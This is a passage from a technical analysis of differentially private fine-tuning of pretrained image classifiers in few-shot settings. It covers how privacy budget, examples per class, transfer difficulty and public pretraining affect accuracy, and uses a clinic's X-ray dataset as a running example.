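With 25 shots at epsilon = 4, accuracy is 66.2%. In these last three settings, the product of epsilon and shots is always 100, and accuracy stays within about five points even though the budget changes by a factor of four. Changing only one factor has a far larger effect. Accuracy is 22.4% with 25 shots at epsilon = 1, and 87.0% with 100 shots at epsilon = 4.

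The three results are even closer together when measured as gaps to a non-private model with the same number of shots. The gap is 20.0 points with 100 shots, 21.5 with 50 and 23.2 with 25.

The same check can be made wherever the grid includes both a number of shots and half that number. The next table shows how CIFAR-100 accuracy changes when the number of shots is halved and the budget is doubled. If accuracy depended only on the product of shots and budget, every entry in the three private columns would be zero. The last column shows how accuracy changes when the shots are halved without privacy.

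| Shots | Epsilon 1 to 2 | Epsilon 2 to 4 | Epsilon 4 to 8 | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | −0.6 | −4.3 | −9.7 | −5.1 |
| 50 to 25 | −2.1 | −2.9 | −4.4 | −1.2 |
| 100 to 50 | −2.5 | −0.4 | −3.4 | −1.0 |
| 500 to 250 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

*Change in accuracy in percentage points, ViT-B with FiLM, calculated from the CIFAR-100 results above.*

Up to epsilon = 4, the rule holds to within about four points, and many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The good agreement in the last row is weak evidence because all of those models are within three points of non-private accuracy, which leaves little room for disagreement.

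The rule fails most clearly between epsilon = 4 and epsilon = 8. Ten shots at epsilon = 4 give 35.3% accuracy, while five shots at epsilon = 8 give 25.6%. About half of this drop also occurs without privacy, as the last column shows. The rest is consistent with noise falling more slowly than 1/epsilon at large budgets. For a single noisy release with the deltas used here, raising epsilon from 4 to 8 reduces the noise by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 2. Halving the shots at the same time therefore leaves roughly a tenth more noise relative to what the model can learn about each class, which lowers accuracy by several points on the steep part of the curve.

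The changing delta slightly favors the settings with fewer shots. When Tobaben and colleagues recalculated their budgets at a fixed delta of 0.00001, the budgets of 1, 2 and 4 in the three CIFAR-100 settings whose product is 100 became about 1.16, 2.41 and 5.0. This makes the products about 116, 121 and 125. The settings with fewer shots were slightly less accurate despite their larger products, so extra examples are worth somewhat more than the rule implies.

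CIFAR-10 follows the rule less closely. At a product of 100, accuracy is 89.6% with 100 shots, 91.7% with 50 and 82.8% with 25. The 25-shot figure is much lower, but its interval is ±5.5, and every private FiLM result on CIFAR-10 with 25 shots has an interval of at least ±4.4. Accuracy is also 7 points higher with 50 shots at epsilon = 1 than with 25 shots at epsilon = 2. It is hard to tell from three runs whether the rule fails at 25 shots or the accuracies there are low by chance.

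The product of epsilon and the number of examples per class is still a useful planning rule at budgets up to about epsilon = 4. If the clinic were satisfied with its accuracy at epsilon = 2 with 40 scans per condition but wanted the stronger guarantee of epsilon = 1, it should expect to need about 80 scans per condition.

### Examples per class and total images

A dataset's total size is a poor guide to how well private training will work. With 1,000 images at epsilon = 1 and the same delta, training only the head of ViT-B gives 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.7% on CIFAR-100. The 1,000 images include 100 per class for CIFAR-10 but only ten per class for CIFAR-100.

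CIFAR-100 is also a harder task, which accounts for some of the difference. Without privacy, the same two datasets give 97.0% and 78.7%, a difference of 18 points, compared with 85 points at epsilon = 1. The comparison looks similar at other sizes. With 500 images the private accuracies are 81.5% and 2.8%, and with 5,000 they are 96.4% and 49.0%. CIFAR-100 needs 10,000 images, or 100 per class, to reach 70.9%.

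With 100 images per class, privacy at epsilon = 1 lowers accuracy by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.5 points on CIFAR-100. The noise calculation also predicts a larger drop with more classes.

The clinic could benefit from this if it doesn't need to tell all five conditions apart. Suppose two of the conditions call for one treatment and the other three for another. A classifier that separates only these two groups would have 80 examples of one class and 120 of the other, instead of 40 of each condition, and would choose between two labels instead of five. The gain would be smaller if the scans within a group looked very different from one another, because the model would have to learn several patterns for each label.

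These experiments all use the same number of images for every class, but few real datasets are balanced this way. In an imbalanced dataset, the average number of shots can hide a rare condition that has only five or ten examples and is still on the flat part of the accuracy curve. Wahdany and colleagues list imbalanced data, small datasets and budgets below 1 among the situations in which DP-SGD usually performs poorly.

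### Accuracy on the training images

Private and non-private models fail in different ways when examples are scarce. A non-private model fits nearly all its training images but makes errors on new ones. With ten shots on CIFAR-100, it scores almost 100% on the training set and 84.2% on the test set. Tobaben and colleagues found that at epsilon = 1, training and test accuracy were both low and almost equal, which means the private model had hardly learned even its training images.

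Differential privacy limits how far training accuracy can exceed test accuracy. The guarantee covers every outcome of training, including whether the model classifies a given image correctly, so it limits how much the probability of a correct classification can depend on that image being in the dataset. On average, training accuracy can be at most e^ε times the accuracy on new images, plus δ. Strictly, the comparison is with a model trained on one image fewer, but this makes little difference. At ε = 1 and ten shots, where test accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 5.1%, training accuracy can't exceed about 14%.

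For more accurate models, the limit on errors is more informative. The error rate on new images can be at most e^ε times the training error rate, plus delta. With 50 shots at epsilon = 1, test accuracy is 53.5%, so the model must misclassify at least 17% of its training images. The gap between training and test accuracy that Tobaben and colleagues observed at this budget is much smaller than these limits allow.

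At epsilon = 8 the limits are too loose to matter, and the private models start to behave more like non-private ones. With few examples per class, training accuracy rises faster than test accuracy as the budget grows, so a gap opens between them. Adding examples closes the gap because test accuracy catches up.

How well training accuracy predicts test accuracy therefore depends on the privacy budget. For a non-private few-shot model, a perfect score on the training images gives no indication of how it will do on new patients. At epsilon = 1, training accuracy is a reasonable estimate of test accuracy, which would help a clinic with too few scans to set any aside for testing. The clinic should not share the figure, though, because calculating it uses the private scans again after training, and the model's privacy guarantee doesn't cover its release.

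## How to measure the cost of privacy

A clinic considering epsilon = 1 could ask how much accuracy it would lose with the scans it has, how many more scans it would need to avoid that loss, or how much accuracy it would gain by relaxing the budget to 2. The same datasets can rank in opposite orders depending on the measure. The table gives all three measures for ViT-B with Head and ten shots.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost at epsilon = 1 | Examples needed to lose none | Gain from raising epsilon to 2 |
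|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.4 points | 10 times as many | 14.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.0 points | 20 times as many | 7.0 points |
| SVHN | 12.6 points | 30 times as many | 1.2 points |

*Calculated from the mean accuracies of Tobaben and colleagues.*

Privacy appears to do the least harm on SVHN when measured by lost accuracy, but the most when measured by the number of examples needed. The accuracy loss on SVHN is small because the non-private model reaches only 23.5% with ten shots, where guessing would give about 10%. On CIFAR-10, the non-private model reaches 90.7%. Comparing the share of above-guessing accuracy that privacy removes, which is 75% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on SVHN, is therefore fairer than comparing raw percentage points.

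The accuracy gain from a larger privacy budget is hard to interpret alone, because it is small both when the model has learned almost nothing and when it is close to the accuracy it would reach without privacy.

The right measure depends on what the clinic can change. If it cannot get more scans, the accuracy lost at its current number of shots matters most. If it is planning how much data to collect, it needs to know how many extra examples private training requires.

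### The shot multiplier

Tobaben and colleagues express the need for extra examples as a shot multiplier. They take the accuracy of a non-private model with S₀ shots, where S₀ is 5 or 10, and find the smallest number of shots at which the private model does at least as well:

multiplier = (smallest S with A_ε(S) ≥ A_∞(S₀)) / S₀.

A_ε(S) is the median accuracy of three runs at privacy budget ε with S shots. Tobaben and colleagues interpolate linearly between neighbouring results to get an accuracy for every whole number of shots from 1 to 500.

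Averaged over the three datasets, the two backbones and both values of S₀, the multiplier is about 4 to 8 at epsilon = 8, depending on which layers are trained. At epsilon = 1, it ranges from about 20 times as many examples for Head to about 35 times for All. A worked example shows that part of this difference comes from how the multiplier's target is set, so the figures alone don't show how much more data privacy requires when the whole network is trained.

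On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B, non-private Head reaches 78.7% accuracy with 10 shots. At epsilon = 1, Head reaches 70.9% with 100 shots and 82.1% with 250. Linear interpolation between these two results gives about 205 shots for 78.7%, so private training takes about 20 times as many shots to reach the same accuracy.

Non-private All scores 85.3% with ten shots, so private All has to reach 85.3% rather than 78.7%. Private All scores 80.2% with 250 shots and 85.7% with 500. Linear interpolation between these scores gives about 482 shots, a multiplier of 48. The last column of the next table instead uses Head's target for all three options.

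| Trainable layers | Non-private accuracy, 10 shots | Private shots to match it | Private shots to reach 78.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 78.7% | 205 | 205 |
| FiLM | 84.2% | 242 | 180 |
| All | 85.3% | 482 | 237 |

*CIFAR-100, ViT-B, epsilon = 1. The published accuracy tables give means rather than medians, so these figures can differ slightly from the multipliers that Tobaben and colleagues plot.*

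With a common target, All needs only 16% more examples than Head, instead of more than twice as many, and FiLM needs the fewest. Published multipliers therefore partly reflect different targets, and they also depend on how well each option works without privacy. Non-private All needs only about five shots to reach 78.7%, so even at this common target, private All needs about 44 times as many examples as its non-private version, compared with 20 times for Head. Both ratios are correct, but the clinic needs to know how many scans to collect, so it should compare the numbers in the last column.

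Averaging hides similar differences between datasets. Tobaben and colleagues report that the multiplier is about the same for all three datasets, roughly 30 at epsilon = 1 and 6 at epsilon = 8. For ViT-B with ten non-private shots, the calculation above gives similar averages at epsilon = 1: 28 for CIFAR-10, 31 for CIFAR-100 and 33 for SVHN. But the individual multipliers in these averages range from 10 (Head on CIFAR-10) to 48 (All on either CIFAR dataset). A clinic that planned to train only a head could misjudge the multiplier by a factor of three if it used the dataset average.

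The number of shots needed to reach a given accuracy rises as the privacy budget shrinks. To reach 78.7% on CIFAR-100, Head needs about 39 shots at epsilon = 8, 68 at epsilon = 4, 105 at epsilon = 2 and 205 at epsilon = 1. Tobaben and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but here the number of shots is closer to inversely proportional to epsilon. Halving epsilon from 2 to 1 nearly doubles the number of shots, as expected if accuracy depends on the product of epsilon and shots, but halving it from 8 to 4 raises the number by a factor of only 1.7.

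### Where the multiplier breaks down

The published multiplier for ViT-B with All on SVHN, with S₀ = 5, is 1 at every budget, which would mean that privacy requires no extra shots. With only five examples per digit, the non-private model does no better than guessing, and a private model can match that with a single shot, so the formula would actually give 1/5. All's average multiplier at epsilon = 1 is 35 across twelve values, and would be about 38 without this one.

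If the private model never matches the non-private model's accuracy, an experiment can give only a lower bound on how many more shots privacy requires. Without privacy, a ResNet-50 with all parameters fine-tuned scores 42.2% on SVHN with ten shots. At epsilon = 1, the same network scores only 32.1% with 500 shots, the most that Tobaben and colleagues tested, so it needs more than 50 times as many shots to match the non-private result.

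Even an ordinary multiplier can be very uncertain, because the curves flatten near their tops, where a small increase in the target accuracy requires many more shots. Non-private Head reaches 90.7% ± 4.7 on CIFAR-10 with ten shots. Using the two ends of that interval as targets gives multipliers of about 7 and 27 at epsilon = 1. Linear interpolation between results also biases the multiplier slightly upward, because accuracy usually rises faster just after one tested value than just before the next.

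The clinic has 40 scans per condition, and the published multipliers cover only non-private models with 5 or 10. The noisy class-mean classifier suggests that the multiplier falls as this number grows. If σ is the privacy noise in a class sum and s the spread of scores within a class, a private model with S shots has the same total error as a non-private one with S₀ when

σ²/S² + s²/S = s²/S₀.

With the earlier values for epsilon = 1 (σ = 3.73 and s = 0.1), the multiplier is about 12 for S₀ = 10 and 6 for S₀ = 40. The decline is milder on CIFAR-100, where Head's multiplier is about 23 for 5 non-private shots, 20 for 10 and 17 for 25. With 40 non-private shots, accuracy is already slightly higher than Head achieves at epsilon = 1 with up to 500 shots. The clinic should treat a multiplier of 20 as a rough guide for the smallest datasets and not apply it to its 40 scans.

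### The S-shaped curve

How much accuracy a larger budget adds depends on the shape of the curve of accuracy against epsilon. Yang, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy*, derive this shape for a very simple classifier, a logistic regression with two classes and one input x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model learns a single coefficient ξ from n examples and predicts the positive class whenever ξx is positive.

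This method adds noise to ξ once, after training, instead of using DP-SGD. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, so delta can be zero. One example can change ξ by at most 2/(nλ), where λ is the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. Dividing this maximum by ε gives the scale of the noise.

Since only the sign of the coefficient affects the predictions, the noise does harm only when it is large enough to reverse that sign. For Laplace noise, the probability of a reversal is half of an exponential, which gives

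accuracy = 1 − ½ · exp(−Cε), with C = |ξ|nλ/2.

The formula assumes that the classifier would make no mistakes without noise, so accuracy rises from 50% at ε = 0 towards 100% as ε grows. If λ stays fixed, C is proportional to n, and accuracy depends on the budget and the number of examples only through their product. The noisy class means follow the same rule, although that method is very different.

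On a linear epsilon axis, this curve is steepest at zero and then flattens. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern, with steep losses of accuracy at low epsilon and diminishing returns at high epsilon. The curve is S-shaped only on a logarithmic axis, where each step doubles epsilon. Doubling Cε from 0.01 to 0.02 adds half a point of accuracy, doubling it from 0.5 to 1 adds 12 points, and doubling it from 4 to 8 adds less than one.

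In few-shot training, accuracy can rise slowly at first even on a linear epsilon scale. With five shots on CIFAR-100, FiLM gains 2.4 points of accuracy per unit of epsilon between 1 and 2, and 3.6 between 4 and 8. The one-coefficient model cannot reproduce this, because the accuracy it predicts always rises fastest at the start.

Yang and colleagues define the privacy level as p = −log(ε), so that a higher value means more privacy, and fit two S-shaped curves to real results. One is the sigmoid,

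accuracy = b + L / (1 + exp(k(p − c))),

where b is the accuracy at the floor, b + L the accuracy on the plateau, c the midpoint and k the steepness. The other is the Gompertz function, the form that their derivation produces. The sigmoid is symmetric, whereas the Gompertz curve leaves its floor slowly and reaches its plateau quickly as epsilon grows.

They tested both curves on six datasets, with a delta of 0.00001 and 20 rounds of hyperparameter tuning at each budget. For the tabular datasets Adult and Dutch, they trained logistic regression with DP-SGD at budgets from 0.01 to 0.5. For CIFAR-100, SVHN, SUN397 and PatchCamelyon (images of tissue samples), they fine-tuned a vision transformer with FiLM at budgets from 0.01 to 16, or to 64 for SUN397. They report that both curves fit all six datasets well, and that the sigmoid fits the image datasets slightly better.

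This is fairly weak evidence for a general law. Yang and colleagues give no numerical fit errors, and a curve with four adjustable parameters can fit almost any smooth rise. Several datasets also show only part of an S. Accuracy on Adult and Dutch never reaches a floor, PatchCamelyon shows only the steep part, and SUN397 is still improving at epsilon = 64. For deep networks, the theoretical argument is only that accuracy must lie between guessing and the non-private result, with diminishing returns as it approaches the non-private result. The S is therefore a useful description, but it can't be used to predict where the steep part will be for a new dataset. According to the 2025 survey, the effect of changing epsilon is also hard to predict without testing.

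### Loosening epsilon on the floor, the slope and the plateau

The number of shots largely determines where a given budget falls on the S-shaped curve. The next table shows how much accuracy Head gains on CIFAR-100 each time epsilon doubles.

| Shots | Accuracy at epsilon = 1 | Gain, 1 to 2 | Gain, 2 to 4 | Gain, 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8% | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 25 | 24.2% | 24.5 | 17.0 | 8.8 |
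| 100 | 70.9% | 7.6 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 85.1% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

*Percentage points, ViT-B, calculated from the results of Tobaben and colleagues.*

When accuracy is near its floor, loosening the budget slightly weakens the privacy guarantee and still leaves the model useless. With five shots, doubling epsilon from 1 to 2 raises accuracy to only 5.7%. Each further doubling adds more than the one before, but accuracy is still just 21.7% at epsilon = 8. Using more data or a different method would be better than raising epsilon.

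Where accuracy rises steeply with epsilon, choosing a budget means trading privacy against accuracy. With 25 shots, accuracy doubles between epsilon = 1 and epsilon = 2, and raising epsilon to 4 adds another 17 points. A developer who copies a conventional value such as 1 or 8 may therefore give up a lot of accuracy or privacy for no good reason.

Tightening the privacy budget makes sense where accuracy has plateaued. With 500 shots, reducing epsilon from 8 to 4 lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, and reducing it from 8 to 1 lowers accuracy by 3.4 points.

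The training method also affects where the floor and the plateau are. In *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026), accuracy stopped improving at about epsilon = 8, and training collapsed at epsilon = 3. The collapse was partly numerical. The larger noise pushed more gradients over the fixed clipping bound, which distorted the updates, and eventually the gradients contained invalid numbers. Many of the models in the table above train successfully at epsilon = 1, so this collapse does not show that a budget of 3 is too small in general.

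### Choosing a point on the curve

A developer who knows the privacy–accuracy curve still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a stronger guarantee. In *Automatic Discovery of Privacy–Utility Pareto Fronts*, Avent, González and colleagues (2020) automated the search for this curve, the set of settings at which any improvement in privacy reduces accuracy. Yang and colleagues try to avoid mapping the whole curve, since each point requires a full round of tuning and the developer will use only one.

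One method alternates between two tasks. In the first, the software shows the decision-maker a hypothetical S-shaped curve, and they mark the best point on it. This reveals more than the usual choice between two options because the person compares a whole range of options at once. In the second, the software picks a new privacy level, tunes and trains a model at that level, and updates its estimate of the real curve. It chooses both the next curve to show and the next level to test by estimating which would most improve its final recommendation.

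To interpret the answers, the method needs a formula for what the person wants. It rescales privacy and accuracy to run from 0 to 1 over a range of budgets that the decision-maker sets in advance, and assumes that the person maximizes

min(privacy / w, accuracy / (1 − w)),

where w is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. The best point is the one where the two rescaled quantities are in the ratio w to 1 − w. The model of the decision-maker also allows for some randomness in the choices.

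A weighted sum of privacy and accuracy would be simpler, but on much of an S-shaped curve its maximum is at one end or the other. For example, the accuracy of FiLM with ten shots on CIFAR-100 rises from 5.1% at epsilon = 1 to 53.3% at epsilon = 8. After rescaling, privacy and accuracy add up to 1 at each end of this range, but only to 0.88 at epsilon = 2 and 0.96 at epsilon = 4. A weighted sum would therefore never select either middle budget, whatever the weights.

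The minimum formula with w = 0.5 instead gives a budget of about 3 on the same curve, where accuracy is about 27%. This compromise hardly produces a useful classifier, and a sensible decision-maker might prefer either end of the curve or no model at all. The result also depends on the range of budgets considered, so setting that range is part of the decision. If the decision-maker had ruled out budgets above 4 at the start, the same equal weights would have given a budget of about 2.2, with an accuracy of 18%. Yang and colleagues say the range depends on the application, and suggest an upper limit of about 1 for patient records.

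The formula also treats every doubling of epsilon as an equal loss of privacy, but the risk grows unevenly. For the attacker who starts 10% sure that a scan was in the training set, the upper limit on confidence rises by 22 percentage points between epsilon = 1 and 2, 41 between 2 and 4, and 14 between 4 and 8.

In tests with simulated decision-makers, the method learned preferences more accurately than six existing methods on all six datasets, and its recommendations were generally closer to the best available point. But the simulated decision-makers chose according to the same formula that the method assumes, so the tests show that it learns efficiently when the formula is right, but not whether a hospital's managers would choose that way. The published 2026 version, *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Preferred Trade-off in Differential Privacy*, replaces "optimal" in the earlier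 title with "preferred", which is a better word because the curve alone cannot determine which point is best.

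## When the private images differ from the pretraining images

CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten classes, but with 100 images per class and an epsilon of 1, private fine-tuning of ViT-B reaches about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and only 17% on SVHN. The privacy guarantee and the amount of data are the same, so the difference must come from the task and how well the backbone suits it. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K produced features that already separate cats from trucks, so private fine-tuning only has to match labels to groups of features. Those features carry much less information about which digit a photograph shows, so the model has to learn the rest from the private images.

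### Transfer difficulty

Tobaben and colleagues measure how far a backbone has to change for a new task by comparing two non-private models:

transfer difficulty = 100 × (All − Head) / All,

where All and Head stand for the test accuracies of those two fine-tuning options. If the frozen features already separate the classes, training the whole backbone adds little and the score is close to zero. With 1,000 SVHN images, All reaches 91.6% and Head 43.1%, which gives a score of 52.9. CIFAR-10 scores 1.0 and CIFAR-100 scores 7.8. Scores up to 5 count as low, those from 5 to 10 as medium and anything higher as high.

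The score depends as much on the labels as on how unusual the images look. The dSprites dataset, which consists of simple computer-drawn shapes, scores 71.4 when the label is a shape's position and 37.7 when the label is its orientation, although the images are the same. PatchCamelyon's tissue samples look nothing like ordinary photographs but score only 3.8, and EuroSAT's satellite images score 1.7.

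The score also depends on the number of training images. The published score for CIFAR-10 comes from 100 shots. With five shots, the same formula would give CIFAR-10 a score of 18 and SVHN a score of 6, which reverses their order. SVHN looks easy at five shots only because All is barely more accurate than Head when both are close to guessing.

Changing the backbone can even make the score negative. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a ResNet-50 reaches 61.5% with Head and 59.3% with All, for a score of about −4. The score is negative because training 23.5 million parameters on ten images per class went badly, so it doesn't measure how well the images suit the backbone. Tobaben and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the architecture and the training settings, but find that in practice it matches how hard a dataset is to adapt to. That seems right for differences as large as the one between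 CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but doubtful for differences of a few points.

The clinic should measure the score on a public collection of similar X-rays, because calculating it takes two non-private training runs, and the privacy guarantee for its final model wouldn't cover them.

### Why the gap widens while the multiplier stays similar

Harder datasets lose more accuracy to privacy. The table shows the best of the three fine-tuning options in each cell.

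| Dataset | Transfer difficulty | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 8 | Non-private | Lost at epsilon = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 90.6% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 7.4 points |
| EuroSAT | 1.7 | 81.3% | 91.6% | 96.5% | 15.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.8 | 71.6% | 88.1% | 91.6% | 20.0 points |
| SVHN | 52.9 | 17.0% | 53.4% | 91.2% | 74.2 points |

*ViT-B with about 100 images per class, from the results of Tobaben and colleagues.*

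The SVHN result at epsilon = 1 is worse than it looks, because a program that always answered "1", the most common digit in the test set, would be right about 20% of the time.

On SVHN, accuracy stays near guessing for much longer than on the CIFAR datasets:

| Epsilon | S = 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 26.4 | 43.7 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 23.5 | 41.0 | 68.6 |
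| 4 | 12.5 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 30.3 | 64.8 | 77.5 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 20.9 | 23.4 | 53.4 | 74.3 | 83.7 |
| ∞ | 31.0 | 65.9 | 83.7 | 87.7 | 92.2 | 93.6 |

*SVHN test accuracy in percent, ViT-B with FiLM, from the same study.*

The product of epsilon and shots is still a rough guide to accuracy on SVHN. Accuracy is 43.7% with 500 shots at epsilon = 1 and 41.0% with 250 shots at epsilon = 2. Doubling the product to 1,000 raises these accuracies to 68.6% and 64.8%. The model needs a product of about 1,000 to become useful on SVHN, whereas a product of 100 is enough for accuracies between 66% and 72% on CIFAR-100.

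These large differences are compatible with the finding that the shot multiplier is about 30 at epsilon = 1 on all three datasets. If accuracy rises linearly between the tested numbers of shots, FiLM with 100 shots at epsilon = 1 is as accurate as non-private FiLM with about 4.6 shots on CIFAR-10, 4.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 on SVHN. Privacy therefore cancels the benefit of a broadly similar share of the examples on each dataset, but those examples would have improved accuracy by very different amounts. Non-private FiLM already reaches 90% on CIFAR-10 with fewer than five shots and gains only eight more points by 100, while on SVHN it gains 71 points between three shots and 100.

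For SVHN, the evidence that the multiplier stays the same is weak. It comes from matching non-private models trained with 5 or 10 shots, where FiLM's accuracy is only 22% and 31%. The first useful non-private result is 65.9% at 25 shots, which private FiLM does not reach at epsilon = 1 even with 500 shots. At epsilon = 8, it would match that result with about 190 shots, a multiplier of 7.6. The same calculation gives 6.2 on CIFAR-100. This agreement is encouraging, but the 65.9% has an interval of ±21.8.

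The widening gap has some theoretical support. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses a small network trained on public data and then privately fine-tuned on data rotated by an angle θ. A larger angle makes the pretrained features less useful, and the error after private fine-tuning increases with θ. One reason to expect this is that a network with poor features starts with a higher error and needs more steps, and therefore more noise.

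### Nineteen datasets with 1,000 images each

VTAB-1k covers a much wider range of tasks than the CIFAR datasets and SVHN. Its 19 datasets fall into three groups: natural photographs, specialized images from satellites and medicine, and "structured" tasks such as counting objects or judging distances. Tobaben and colleagues set delta to 0.001 throughout. The table shows about half of the datasets, ordered by images per class.

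| Dataset | Images per class | Transfer difficulty | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 8 | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 2–3 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 23.1 | 53.7 |
| Flowers102 | 10 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 96.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 52.9 | 83.8 |
| Pets (breeds) | 27 | 1.1 | 39.3 | 83.6 | 91.8 |
| dSprites (position) | 63 | 71.4 | 8.0 | 29.8 | 68.1 |
| EuroSAT (land use) | 100 | 1.7 | 79.6 | 91.0 | 96.5 |
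| SVHN | 100 | 52.9 | 25.1 | 52.4 | 79.1 |
| CLEVR (object count) | 125 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Retinopathy | 200 | 0.2 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| PatchCamelyon | 500 | 3.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 82.8 |

*Test accuracy in percent, ViT-B with FiLM. Images per class are averages.*

Flowers102 is one of the easiest datasets for transfer, and a non-private head on the frozen backbone classifies 99.3% of the test images correctly. At epsilon = 1, private accuracy is only about 15%, because there are about ten images of each flower and the noise hides what they have in common. EuroSAT has a slightly higher transfer difficulty but ten times as many images per class, and reaches about 80%.

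Suitable features do improve accuracy at larger privacy budgets. Flowers102 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images per class, and classifiers for both are nearly useless at epsilon = 1, but at epsilon = 8 accuracy is 96.4% on Flowers102 and 52.9% on CIFAR-100. This agrees with the earlier result that noise does less damage when the features of each class lie close together. Having many images per class doesn't help much if the features are unsuitable, as the results for SVHN and CLEVR show.

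Every VTAB-1k dataset has 1,000 images, so those with few images per class also have many classes. VTAB-1k alone can't separate the effects of the two, but the ten-shot results on CIFAR-10 show that having few images per class can severely reduce accuracy even with only ten classes.

The same pattern makes group averages a misleading guide to which kinds of images are easier to classify accurately under differential privacy. At epsilon = 1, FiLM averages 17.0% on the natural photographs and 62.9% on the specialized images because most of the natural datasets have dozens or hundreds of classes, while three of the four specialized ones have ten or fewer.

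One of those three is Retinopathy, a set of retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. Its accuracy hardly changes between epsilon = 1 and no privacy. Tobaben and colleagues found that the models predict the most common class at every budget. About 74% of the images show no disease, so a model that never detects any is right about 74% of the time. With a ResNet-50 and all parameters trainable, every private run scores exactly 73.6%, which suggests that the model has learned only to predict the majority label. The dataset's transfer difficulty of 0.2 is meaningless because Head and All both fail in this way.

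Class frequencies probably also explain why FiLM scores higher on SVHN in VTAB-1k (25.1%) than in the experiment with exactly 100 images per digit (17.0%), though both use 1,000 images at epsilon = 1. A random sample contains more 1s than any other digit, and a model can learn this pattern despite a lot of noise, but a balanced sample removes it. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to judge a private model on an imbalanced medical dataset. The clinic should at least check how many cases of each condition the model detects.

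### The objection to public pretraining

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, argued that the impressive results of private fine-tuning may tell us little about how well it works on sensitive data. All ten CIFAR-10 classes have identical labels in ImageNet. A model pretrained on ImageNet has therefore already learned to recognize a cat, and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 mostly adapts it to small, blurry pictures. Removing duplicate images doesn't solve this, because the two datasets still contain the same kinds of image. Some researchers also pretrain on JFT as the public dataset and treat ImageNet as private, even though JFT is secret and anyone can download ImageNet.

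Such benchmarks make it hard to tell better private training from better pretraining. Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data represent sensitive tasks well, and a pretrained model needs little or no private data. In "Privacyland", sensitive tasks have little in common with any public data, and pretraining on web images may hardly help. Only experiments on data that resemble real sensitive data can show which world we are in.

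In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) provided evidence for the first. They pretrained a network on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned it privately on two large collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a random image with a condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50% however rare the condition is, so class imbalance doesn't inflate AUC the way it can inflate accuracy on Retinopathy.

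| Dataset | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 8 | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 86.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 76.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% |

*AUC of the networks that Berrada and colleagues fine-tuned.*

A later version of the position paper accepts these results as evidence for Transfermania, but points out that the study didn't train a private model from scratch, so it's unclear how much of the AUC came from pretraining.

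In 2024, Thaker, Setlur and colleagues made that comparison in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, using PatchCamelyon and two satellite datasets, fMoW and RESISC45. Their backbone was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, of which only about 0.03% are satellite or aerial images. Without fine-tuning, it did no better than guessing on PatchCamelyon and fMoW. Private fine-tuning still beat private training from scratch on all three datasets at budgets from 0.3 to 5, by up to 67%. The gain was only about 4% on PatchCamelyon, where training from scratch already worked fairly well. On the satellite datasets, training from scratch reached only around 10% accuracy at small budgets.

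Thaker and colleagues explain this with a linear model. Suppose the private task is completely different from the public ones, but all of them depend on the same k directions in the d-dimensional feature space. Public data can then reveal those directions even if the data contain no information about the private labels. The private data have to determine k numbers instead of d, which reduces both the number of examples required and the damage from noise.

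There is good evidence that pretraining can help with unfamiliar images, but not when the private dataset is small. The full RESISC45 dataset has 700 images per class, while the VTAB-1k version has only about 22. On that version, FiLM scores 22.0% at epsilon = 1, compared with 87.0% without privacy. The 2025 review *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* still called it unclear whether public pretraining helps with images when the public and private data differ greatly.

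*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (January 2026) compares several starting points for private fine-tuning on chest X-rays. Pretraining on ordinary photographs beat random starting weights by 14.7% to 22.5% in AUC, averaged over the conditions. Networks pretrained on other X-rays, from MIMIC-CXR, lost less accuracy to privacy than networks given either kind of photograph pretraining, and they needed less training at every budget. A developer can therefore partly choose how far the public images are from the private ones, and the clinic would do better to look for a backbone trained on radiographs than for a larger one trained on photographs.

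Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini's main objection, which they consider more serious than the overlap of benchmarks, is that publicly accessible web data can still be sensitive. People who post a photograph or a phone number for one purpose don't expect it to end up in a model, and sometimes others post it without their knowledge. The language model GPT-2 could complete the phone number of a real person, "Peter W.", who had once included it in a document. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its customers' messages at an epsilon of 0.1 and advertise the result as privacy-preserving, even though the model could still reveal Peter's number.

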